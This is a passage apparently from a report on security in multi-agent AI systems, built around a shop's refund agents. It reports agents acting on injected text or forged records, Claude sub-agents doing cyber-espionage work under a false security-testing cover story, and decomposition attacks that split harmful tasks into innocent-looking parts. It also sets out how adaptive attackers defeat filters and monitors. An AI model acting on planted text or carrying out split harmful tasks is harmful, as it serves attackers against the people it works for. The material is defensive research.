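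Simple precautions also helped in a setting like that of Claude Code and Codex. In a smaller test, the error rate was 15 in 40 without precautions and 3 in 40 when the sub-agent had to quote the original record. Adding a verifier told only that the store might be unreliable reduced it to 1 in 40, and an orchestrator told to read the record directly made no errors. Forty trials each are too few to rank these precautions, but the results suggest that the models were able to check the record and that delegation had removed the occasion to do so. Claude Code's orchestrator took about half as many steps when it delegated, and the attack did not work in a code repository, where checking took one quick search.

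Forged text that explicitly instructed any automated reader failed everywhere Wang and Mannby tried it. The forgeries that succeeded looked like records and gave no instructions. OpenAI's ranking denies a sub-agent's report any authority to give instructions, but a model can follow that rule perfectly and still believe a false statement in the report. For example, the service agent would ignore "Refund order 7604" in the tracking agent's report, but could still believe a false statement that "Order 7604 was lost in transit," which is the kind of information it asked for.

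### Six agents reading financial filings

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared routes of attack within one system. They built a chain of six agents that analysed companies' financial filings: an orchestrator and five specialists, for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The attacker could plant text that an agent would read, but did not control the agents. They defined 14 kinds of attack and wrote 50 hostile texts for each, revising those that failed early on. They counted an attack as successful when an agent acted outside its permitted role.

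| Route | Success before defences | Success after four defences |
|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool results and documents | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 3.4% |
| Overall, as reported | 31.2% | 4.2% |

Attacks sent in messages between agents succeeded more often than attacks in users' input, but this doesn't settle whether models question other agents less, because the attacks on each route had different texts, targets and goals. For example, the user's input went to the orchestrator, while some of the messages between agents went to specialists. The two studies also rank the routes differently. In Lupinacci and colleagues' tests, poisoned documents were the least successful route and peer agents the most. In this study, documents were the most successful and other agents came in the middle.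 If the sender's identity decided the outcome, the two studies should agree more closely.

The four defences were signed messages with a record of their origin, a filter at each agent's boundary, tools restricted to each agent's role, and a monitor for unusual traffic. Signing had the largest effect on messages between agents, where it alone cut the attack rate from 31% to 2.8%. Paul and Nandy explain that injected instructions cannot forge a valid signature. This explanation doesn't seem to fit their own attacker, who misleads a genuine agent into writing the hostile message. That agent would sign it like any other, just as the service agent would sign the shop's bad refund request. A record of origin could help if the refund agent's software acted on it, but the published figures don't separate its effect from the signature's.

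Restricting tools blocked every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role but didn't change the 31%. A misled agent can still misuse the tools it's supposed to have.

The 4.2% total doesn't match the figures for the four routes, which average about 3.2% given that each kind of attack had the same number of texts. The difference hardly affects the conclusion that the defences worked against these texts, but it's a reason not to quote the total as a precise rate.

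A test on a system this small can show that an attack is possible and give a rough idea of which defence affects which route, but it can't show how often attacks would succeed on other systems. Paul and Nandy ran everything on three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest rate of the three, which pushes every figure upwards. With 50 texts per attack, the margins of error are also wide. For example, 18 successes, or 36%, would be compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 50%. The texts were fixed, and an attacker who adapts to the defences may do better, a limit that applies to testing in general.

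### The same words from a different sender

Measuring whether models trust agents more than people requires changing only the stated sender while keeping the request, standing instructions and tools the same. None of these three studies does this. The closest comparison is a control in Wang and Mannby's study that gave models the same false report in two ways. Models accepted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it arrived as a sub-agent's tool result, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer.

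Both senders in the control were agents, so it doesn't measure how models respond to people. It does show that "another agent" is too broad a category, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected the false report every time it came as a peer's message but accepted it as a tool result. Perhaps they treated the tool result as the outcome of a search they had ordered and the peer's message as an opinion. The control also tested only a factual claim, and a model may respond differently to a request for action.

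The sender's claimed status also affects whether models give way. In another of Wang and Mannby's simulations, 13 models answered a question correctly and lost access to the source, and then either a "peer" or an "expert" contradicted them. Ten of the 13 gave up the right answer more often for the expert. GPT-4o mini gave it up 176 times out of 180 for the expert and 78 times for the peer, while GPT-5.5 gave it up 20 times for the expert and never for the peer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't give way to either. When the source was still visible and the expert cited evidence, 12 of the 13 models made no errors.

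Because of these differences between models, a figure from mid-2025 may not hold for the models of late 2026. Lupinacci and colleagues found a large increase in compliance when a request came through a peer, but their test did not separate several possible causes. Wang and Mannby used recent models but tested whether they believed a report, not whether they complied with a request. Paul and Nandy used old models and different attacks on each route. None of these studies measured the size of the effect, if there is one, in today's models.

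The size of that effect matters a good deal for a request to install unknown software, because a suspicious model could notice something odd in the request. It matters less for the shop, because the one-line refund request contains nothing odd for even a suspicious model to notice. To catch the error, the refund agent would have to look up the approval, as the orchestrator did when Wang and Mannby told it to read the record itself. The shop can require that lookup no matter who sends the request.

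## Can a called agent see a harmful purpose in its own small part of the task?

The refund agent can check the shop's records to see whether an order went missing or a supervisor approved a payment, but it can't find out why the customer is asking. Suppose customer 58 reports that a parcel never arrived. The order is genuine, the courier's record is unclear, and the refund agent pays, as most shops would. If the same household has made twenty such claims this month under different accounts, the payment is probably fraud, but the twentieth request looks no different from the first.

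Delegation makes this problem more common because calling agents exist to divide work. Surapani and colleagues point out that even in an honest chain, the final action can be properly authenticated but no longer connected to what the user authorised.

A malicious user can also divide the task before any agent receives it. In what researchers call a decomposition attack, each request is harmless by itself, but together the requests achieve something a model would have refused to do.

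### The same tasks, whole and in parts

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a test for such attacks. It has 253 harmful tasks, set in a simulated workplace with real database, code-hosting, chat and file-storage software. Nearly half concern financial crime or tampering with audit records, and the rest include data theft and harassment. A language model divided each task into three to nine parts, six on average.

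The test depends on the parts being harmless on their own. To check this, Kothamasu and colleagues showed each part, without the rest of its task, to three guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Each guard model labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. In a random sample of 150 parts, human judgements matched the guard models' labels 95% to 99% of the time.

They then gave tools to seven models: GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3-Coder-30B. Each model received every task both as a whole and in parts. Each part began in a new conversation, as it would if an attacker opened a new account each time. Only the changes the agent had made in the workplace, such as saved files, carried over.

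| | Whole task | Task in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, refused | 88% to 96% | 6% to 17% |
| Six models, completed in full | at most 3% | 43% to 68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused | 24% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, completed in full | 16% | 32% |

Refusing any one part counted as refusing the whole task. If about 3% of parts looked suspicious on their own and were spread evenly across tasks, roughly one task in six would contain such a part. That alone could explain the few remaining refusals, even if no model recognised the larger purpose.

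When a model failed to complete a divided task, it had usually made a mistake in operating the software. Refusals accounted for between 3% and 32% of the failures, depending on the model. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller models from the same companies. Kothamasu and colleagues read through the runs and attributed this to overthinking rather than caution. Models that make fewer mistakes would presumably complete more of these tasks.

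Calling the low refusal rates a failure of judgement would be a little unfair, because honest employees ask for the same things every day and an agent that refused them would be useless. DecompBench has no honest tasks built from the same parts, so it can't measure how many of those a more suspicious agent would refuse.

These tests had no calling agent, but a model that receives one part of a task and no earlier conversation is in much the same position as the sub-agents in Anthropic's toolkit, which start with a single prompt. The results for whole tasks suggest that a calling agent would usually refuse if the user gave it the entire task. The danger is greater when the user divides the task first or the attacker runs the calling agent.

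### What Claude's sub-agents were told

Attackers ran the calling side in an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

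The attackers' system gave Claude sub-agents separate technical tasks, each of which "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The sub-agents had no access to the wider context. The operators also claimed to work for genuine security firms and to be testing defences. This was plausible because security firms do carry out test break-ins for clients, and the technical work is much the same whether or not the target has agreed.

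Anthropic's report doesn't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of the cover story. It includes none of the prompts, and it doesn't give the number of sub-agents or whether any of them refused. It is also unclear about what divided the work. In one passage, Claude is the orchestrator that breaks the attack into tasks. Elsewhere, the attackers' own software assigns the work and tracks progress. If Claude divided the work, at least one instance had a fairly broad view of the operation and still accepted the cover story, so missing context would explain the sub-agents' behaviour but not the orchestrator's.

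Claude's training did not stop the campaign at the start. Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained, reaching several operations a second at its peak. Anthropic then needed ten days to map the full extent. It could see the pattern because the attackers had sent so much of the work through its model.

### An honest user and a malicious agent

Dividing a task can also expose an honest user to a malicious agent further down the chain. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) studied chains in which no agent is in charge. Each agent does the part it can and passes the rest to another agent, which a different organisation may run. Nobody sees all of the work. The study assumes one malicious agent and an honest user, so its results apply only indirectly to a malicious user.

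One study tested teams of four agents on puzzles in which each agent holds facts that the others need. With GPT-6.1-sol, work reached the malicious agent in about 70% of runs. When that agent rewrote the user's task, the team always failed. When it told an honest agent to return a false answer, the attack succeeded 86% of the time. In some of the other runs, the honest agent recognised that the answer was false and gave the right one. A called agent can therefore sometimes detect a malicious instruction, at least when it has the original question and the earlier findings to compare it with.

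As a defence, Laws and colleagues had each agent sign its message and include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, starting with the user's signed request. This makes later tampering with the record detectable. An auditor then checks the signatures and uses a language model to look for misconduct that the signatures can't reveal. The checks identified the malicious agent in 98% of attacks, although sometimes they could only narrow the blame to two agents. The researchers had told the auditing model that exactly one agent was malicious and that it had to name one. The 98% therefore measures how well the system assigns blame after an attack, not how often it would raise a false alarm when every agent was honest.

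A malicious user would undermine this arrangement. The signature would prove that the harmful request was genuine, and agents that carried it out faithfully would have nothing to hide from the auditor. Also, the user is normally the one who calls in the auditor, after getting a wrong answer or an unexpectedly large bill.

### Sending the original request along

If a calling agent's summary has removed the warning signs, an obvious remedy is to send the user's request along with the summary. *SentinelAgent* (2026) proposes a signed token for each delegation, which contains the user's intent as text and in a numerical form that software can process. Each token links to the previous one, and the chain must start with a person. The signed record designed by Laws and colleagues also carries the user's first message, so the next agent in their tests could detect a rewritten task as soon as it arrived.

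Seeing the original request would help with customer 12, whose own words show that the supervisor's approval is only a claim. It wouldn't help with DecompBench's divided tasks, because each part is already an original request. In the espionage campaign, the original request would presumably have included the cover story.

Forwarding more text also exposes more private information, and agents already share too much. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) describe a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing. They tested five models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. In 68.8% of runs, messages between agents contained private details that the task didn't require, compared with 27.2% for final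 answers.

El Yagoubi and colleagues count such a message as a leak even if no outsider reads it, so these figures measure oversharing more than harm. Their standard is data minimisation, the legal principle that each party should receive only what its task requires, which conflicts directly with this remedy. A scheduling agent can book an appointment without knowing the patient's diagnosis, and a called agent can usually do its part without knowing the user's wider purpose. Under a strict reading, the calling agent should therefore leave out the context that might reveal a harmful purpose.

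### Stating a purpose with each subtask

A short statement of purpose reveals less than a whole conversation. In Muruaga's design, whoever starts a session declares its purpose before the agents begin, and no model can infer or change it later. The declaration states the goal in a sentence and lists the actions and resources the goal requires. It can narrow the session's permissions but never widen them, and ordinary code can enforce this limit.

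If the declared purpose in the shop were "resolve the lost parcel on order 7604", the refund agent would have a reason to question a request to change a price. The same applies to the ServiceNow administrator, whose purpose covered only one ticket. A declared purpose is most useful in cases like these, where the user is honest and the trouble comes from hostile text or a confused agent.

A malicious user can declare a false purpose. In the formal model of agents working together in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026), one agent can delegate an obligation to another, but not an intent. This is a rule of the model and not an experimental result, but it describes the called agent's position well. The refund agent can take on the duty to pay, but it has only someone else's account of what the payment is for.

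A false purpose may be worse than none, because a called agent that receives a respectable reason with every subtask may ask fewer questions. The espionage operators said they were doing defensive testing, and this helped persuade Claude to take part.

Sharing only the purpose reveals less private information than sharing the full request, but it can still reveal some. "Book travel for the merger talks", for example, discloses a company's secret. A vaguer purpose, such as "book business travel", would protect the secret but fit almost any trip, leaving the called agent little to check the request against.

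### Watching the whole session

An operator can have a separate monitor read everything instead of asking each called agent to judge its own part. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much this helps, using about 6,200 artificial agent transcripts, some with divided tasks and others with prompt injections. The monitors were language models that scored each step for suspicion, with thresholds set to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

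On divided tasks, a monitor that saw one message at a time caught 78% of the harmful conversations, while one that read the whole conversation up to that point caught 96%. The single-message monitor may have caught so many because, in many of these transcripts, the agent did something plainly harmful well before the end. DecompBench used different tasks, and their single parts hardly ever looked harmful. With parts as harmless-looking as those, a single-message monitor would have much less to detect, and reading the whole conversation might help more.

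Detecting a harmful conversation is also easier than raising the alarm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues counted a first alarm as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. The monitor that caught 96% of harmful conversations timed its first alarm well in only 17% of harmful conversations. Monitors told to judge the agent's actions rather than the content of the whole conversation did so in 33% to 50%. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early. An early alarm can still prevent harm, but it interrupts a user before the agent has done anything wrong and gives a human reviewer less evidence.

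Monitors that judged actions were also much better at catching prompt injection than the monitor that judged the whole conversation's content, which did little better than chance. But with most of the models tested, the monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step. In a real service, many of those alarms would send a conversation to human review after the agent had already dealt with the problem. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and regard its false alarms as an ethical question.

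One session may not be enough to reveal a harmful purpose either, since an attacker can spread the work over several days and accounts. Connecting the pieces requires someone to keep records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason the company began retaining business customers' data for 30 days with Claude Fable 5. Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. OpenAI faced the same problem with customers whose data it did not retain. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may appear only over several interactions, while the company's existing checks for these customers examined each interaction separately.

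Both companies have looked for a compromise:

- Anthropic plans to let customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. Its automated systems would search them for signs of misuse and send any alarm to the customer, with no need for Anthropic's staff to read the conversations.
- OpenAI has been testing a system that looks for patterns over related interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

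Anthropic's plan suits a bank whose login has been stolen, because the bank would want to be alerted. It would help less if the customer were the attacker, since the alerts would go to the attacker. The plan was still being phased in during the autumn of 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic offered some eligible customers zero retention for their internal applications, which leaves Anthropic no stored history to search for patterns.

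### When no one can watch the whole task

All of this assumes that one organisation can see the whole task. If the agents belong to several companies, each company has only its own part of the record. Suppose a fraudster falsely reports a lost parcel to each of ten shops. Each shop receives one ordinary claim and can't read the other shops' customer records, which are rightly confidential. The agent that made the claims has a record of all ten, but it works for the fraudster.

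Model companies have the same limitation. Anthropic says it can see only how people use Claude. Kothamasu and colleagues note that a defence which tracks each user's recent requests fails if the attacker splits the task across accounts or models. Two companies could therefore each monitor their own models well and still see no reason to raise an alarm.

AI companies could share what they find, and they have taken some steps towards this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) that managing serious AI risks requires timely information to reach the right organisations. Its members already have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications*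 (2025) describes that agreement as limited to national security and public safety, and finds the details of its use unclear. A run of false refund claims would fall well outside the agreement, and even a serious cyberattack could be over before one company's warning reached another.

A signed record like the one Laws and colleagues designed could work across companies only if every company adopted the same protocol and trusted the same auditor. It would also give each agent a copy of the work done before it, including details earlier companies might not want to share. Each record covers only one task, so ten separate refund claims would produce ten separate records, none of which would show a problem.

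The called agent's operator can check its own records for signs of abuse. A shop, for example, can count how many parcels sent to one address have been reported missing and hold the next refund for a person to review. It can't find out why the customer wants the refund or what they have claimed elsewhere.

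## Why can testing and filters not prove that bad inputs are impossible?

Before the shop lets its refund agent pay out real money, its developers will probably send the agents thousands of test requests, add a filter to catch suspicious text, and test again. If the developers choose the tests well and find no wrong payments, the results can show that requests causing wrong payments are rare among ordinary customers. But the results can't show that such requests are impossible, because the refund agent accepts free text and nobody can try more than a tiny share of what a customer might write.

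### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the developers pick 3,000 requests at random from those the service agent relays, and the refund agent handles every one correctly. Let p be the share of all such requests that it would get wrong. A random request goes right with probability 1 − p, so 3,000 independent requests all go right with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

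(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 3,000 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

At 50,000 relayed requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 50 wrong payments a day. The real number may be much lower, or even zero, because 0.1% is only the highest rate that the tests leave plausible. After n tests without a failure, this upper bound is about 3/n, so the developers would need 150,000 clean tests to bring it down to one wrong payment a day. More tests would lower the bound further, but no number of tests would bring it to zero.

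The calculation also depends on how the developers ran the tests. Three thousand variations on one complaint are not independent tests, and they reveal little about other complaints. The old results may not hold for a new version of the model. Testers have to notice each failure. A tester who saw the shop pay $480 on order 7731 would count that as a success unless they checked who had asked for it.

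### An attacker does not choose at random

The bound covers requests that arrive by chance. Suppose one request in ten million has a wording that makes the refund agent pay when it shouldn't. At 50,000 requests a day, honest customers would use that wording by chance about once every 200 days. An attacker who found it could use it in every message and succeed every time. The developers' 0.1% bound would still be correct for ordinary traffic, but it wouldn't apply to the attacker.

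Attackers also get more than one try. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The paper describes the probability of failure as climbing "toward certainty", which slightly overstates the results. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Still, a developer who tried each task only once would have greatly underestimated how often an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed.

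Short tests can also miss failures that appear only after a long search. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had an automated attacker try to extract secrets from a model's standing instructions. It made ten attempts per round and built on whichever had come closest. One defence repeated its security rules at the start and end of the prompt. Against it, the attacker got at most fragments for hundreds of rounds, then got nearly everything in round 277, after about 2,770 attempts.

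### Twelve defences, tested again

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) how much the choice of attacker matters when testing a defence. They attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapt to each one. Ten of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two are meant to stop users from getting forbidden content from a model.

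Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, had reported 2% on a standard set of fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues themselves measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching when they used fixed attacks. The adaptive attacks did far better:

| How the defence works | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
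| Adds wording or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| Uses a separate model to filter text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Uses a separate model to filter text | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't meant to know about | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
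| Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't meant to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested different defences in different ways. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when testing filters, showed them the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Customer 12 wouldn't see that score in the shop's chat window. But in a competition with more than 500 participants, people who got less feedback still found a successful attack for every scenario in a selected group, while automated search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios.

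Nasr and colleagues conclude that "empirical evaluations cannot prove that a defense is robust". At best, an evaluation can show that a determined attempt to break a defence failed. *RAISED* (2026), a study of a training method against injected text, reports an adaptive attack that made no progress against most combinations of model and defence. The study does not count this as evidence of robustness, because the attack software never had a partial success to learn from.

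### Stronger models and stronger attackers

Models have become much harder to attack since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in step with attempts, so the participants had not run out of attacks. OpenAI has since built an automated attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (2026), and used it in training to make GPT-5.6 more robust. By autumn 2026, attacks reused from the competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

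That last figure comes from Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, who then showed how little it settles. Their attacker was a group of 16 agents that shared notes and looked for text that would make a target model call a tool unrelated to its user's task. In one of their 100 scenarios, a user books a tutoring session and the injected text tries to make the model record somebody's blood pressure. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attackers succeeded:

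| Target model | Gemini 3.8 Flash as attacker, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |

A developer who had tested Gemini 4 Argon only against the weaker attacker would have seen no failures in 100 scenarios, and the earlier formula would have given an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. But the stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios, and in 34% when it had about twice as many attempts. The formula's bound is valid only if later attacks resemble the ones in the test.

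Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google normally runs outside the model, so the 34% figure doesn't describe Google's products. They also chose mostly harmless actions, and a model might refuse an obviously harmful one even after an injection had misled it. But harmless-looking actions are the right test for the shop, because paying refunds is a refund agent's ordinary work.

### Why SQL injection had a cure

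Programmers largely stopped SQL injection, the old attack through web forms, with parameterised queries. The program first sends the database a command with a gap in it:

```sql
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the command before it processes the customer's text, which it then compares with the order numbers. Text that looks like a command matches no order. The developers can therefore say that no value will change the command, without having to recognise hostile text. They still need a separate check on who is asking, since 7731 is a valid order number even when customer 12 types it.

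Narisetty and colleagues sum up the history as "detection lost and structure won", but the change was slow. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, and David C dates its peak to around 2010. About a decade of break-ins led to safer defaults, and the attack is now rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

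A language model has no stage at which it fixes its instructions before reading other input. David C recommends marking the customer's words as data because this makes attacks harder, but it doesn't guarantee that they will fail. He is more doubtful about lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a message in endless ways. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

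Even a filter that understood language perfectly would have trouble with the shop's one-line refund request, because it reads the same whether or not the refund is due. Siu and colleagues point out that a filter judging such text alone has to give up either security or usefulness. Blocking the request turns away honest customers, while allowing it lets customer 12 through.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues from cases like this that an attacker can always make a false claim that would make the action appropriate if it were true. A fixed rule that judges only the claims must therefore let some attacks through or block some honest requests. The paper accepts that outside evidence, such as a signed identity or the shop's own records, can settle particular claims, but argues that no set of such checks will cover every claim an attacker could invent. This limit is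 less worrying for a refund agent, which needs only a few facts before it pays, than for a general assistant.

### What the theorems rule out

Several research teams have tried to prove that filters have limits. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. Under this theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Since language models can write programs, no filter can reliably identify every program that would do harm. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines and texts of limited length.

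The second result does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a model can put its answer into any reversible code that a user describes, and the user can decode it. Suppose also that a forbidden text stays forbidden in coded form, because the user ends up with the same content. Then for any permitted text and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. A filter that reads only the output and doesn't know which codes the user can reverse can't rule this out, so to be consistent it has to allow everything or nothing.

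This requires a model that follows complicated coding instructions without mistakes, although one with a tool for running programs may come close. The proof covers a model's output, not its input, and concerns information that reaches a person who can decode it. A payment is different because the payment service acts only on an order number and an amount in the form it expects, which ordinary code can also read.

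Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider filters that have less computing time than the model they protect. They use a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The solver has to calculate

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Without the primes, the only known way is to square r, square the result, and so on t times, and extra computers don't speed this up. Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut. An attacker can therefore quickly lock an instruction inside an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough time unlocks it and obeys, while a much faster filter can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

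The proof assumes that such puzzles are hard, which cryptographers widely believe. It also requires a model built to look for puzzles and carry out what they contain, and Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived. Their result shows that a fast prompt filter can't protect some possible models, but not that anyone could attack a commercial model this way. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence about any particular filter. An operator could also use a filter as powerful as the model, but would then need someone to check that the filter itself was safe. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, including those with more computing time than the model, but it relies on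 an equally artificial definition of harm.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a filter that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can't at once leave every safe prompt unchanged, make every unsafe prompt safe, and treat similar prompts similarly. In a series of prompts that shades gradually from safe to unsafe, the filter changes nothing up to the border. Since it can't make a sudden jump, it must also leave the prompt on the border unchanged, and that prompt is no longer strictly safe. The proof is computer-checked but narrow in scope. It doesn't apply to a filter that rejects requests, which is what the shop would want for a doubtful refund.

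*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) assumes a model that can produce any text. It proves that a filter that never makes a mistake exists exactly when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the rule. An algorithm can do this for "No refund above $500" if the amount has its own field. No algorithm can do it for rules about whether a statement is true or what a program will do when it runs, at least in the general form that the proof covers, so every filter for those rules misjudges infinitely many texts.

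This is less serious than it sounds, because people may never send most of those texts. Amer and colleagues note that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error, so a filter could be imperfect in theory and still very accurate in daily use. They also prove that software can enforce a rule perfectly if it monitors a program's actions, can stop each one, and an algorithm can decide which actions the rule forbids. Designs that support proofs therefore check the action, such as a payment, instead of the text that led to it.

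### What filters are good for

The shop should still use a filter. Many attackers copy a known attack and move on when it fails. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested, but they say that filters stop some of these attackers. Unit 42 did not design its attacks on the Bedrock application to get past Amazon's guardrail, and the guardrail stopped all of them.

Filters also make a determined attacker work harder. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated attacker with a small budget succeeded 28% of the time against PIGuard, compared with 71% for Nasr and colleagues' attacker. The two tests differed in other ways, so the budget may not explain the whole gap. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts also needs a system to practise on. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks tuned on small open models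 didn't work on GPT-5, which suggests that practising on a different model isn't always enough. When the attacker could practise on GPT-5 itself, it succeeded within four independent attempts in 30% of the tasks.

Attempts to attack the shop's own agents leave evidence. David C advises operators to log failed tool calls, because these may come from an attacker who is still refining an attack. The shop could suspend an account after several blocked requests. Suspension would help less against an attacker who has many accounts, or whose attack already works on other models. Dziemian and colleagues found some attack strategies that worked on several model families and in about half of their scenarios.

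A stricter filter also causes problems for honest customers. If it wrongly blocked 1% of 50,000 honest requests a day, 500 customers would have to wait or complain. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks contained nothing obviously hostile, so a filter strict enough to catch them would block many more honest messages.

Adding a second filter can help a good deal, depending on what it misses. Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of hostile requests. The share that gets past both is

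P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Two filters that each miss 10% of malicious requests will together miss only 1% (10% × 10%) if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same requests, in which case the second filter adds nothing. Two copies of one model, or two models trained on the same examples of attacks, are likely to share many mistakes. An adaptive attacker also looks for requests that both filters miss, so testing the pair on ordinary attacks will overstate how well it works.

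Deep and colleagues found that each defence that relied on the model ended in a serious leak when used alone. When they combined these defences with a screen on the user's input, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, and none extracted more than a fragment. Adding a filter that blocked any reply containing text from the secret instructions reduced the count to zero in 15,000 attacks. But the program that counted the leaks also looked for exact text, so both it and the filter would have missed any secret that the model had reworded or encoded.

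## What can a deterministic checking layer guarantee?

Every refund in the shop ends with a program sending an order number and an amount to the payment service. By putting a few lines of ordinary code in front of that step, the shop can prove that no message a customer could write, including messages its developers never thought to test, will produce a refund on somebody else's order. The proof does not rule out a refund that a customer gets by lying.

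### The model proposes, and other code decides

Security engineers call code in this position a reference monitor. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes one for agents' tool calls and lists the three properties traditionally required of such monitors. Every action must pass through the monitor, the programs it controls must be unable to alter it, and people must be able to analyse and test it. A language model does badly on the third property because developers can't work out from its parameters what it will do with every input, whereas they can read every line of a short program.

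The refund agent's model may read anything, including the customer's own words. It then produces a typed request with an order number and an amount. It has no key to the payment service, because only this function has one:

```python
def refund(token, order_id, cents):
    customer = verify(token).subject
    with database.lock(order_id) as order:
        if order.customer != customer:
            return "refused: another customer's order"
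        if not 0 < cents <= order.paid - order.refunded:
            return "refused: amount not available"
        order.refunded += cents
        payment_service.pay_back(order, cents)
        return "paid"
```

The refund agent's software attaches the customer's signed token, so the model cannot choose which customer the token names. The amount must be a whole number of cents, which rules out the non-numeric amounts that ScopeGate's early version accepted. The lock makes a second request on the same order wait until the first has finished.

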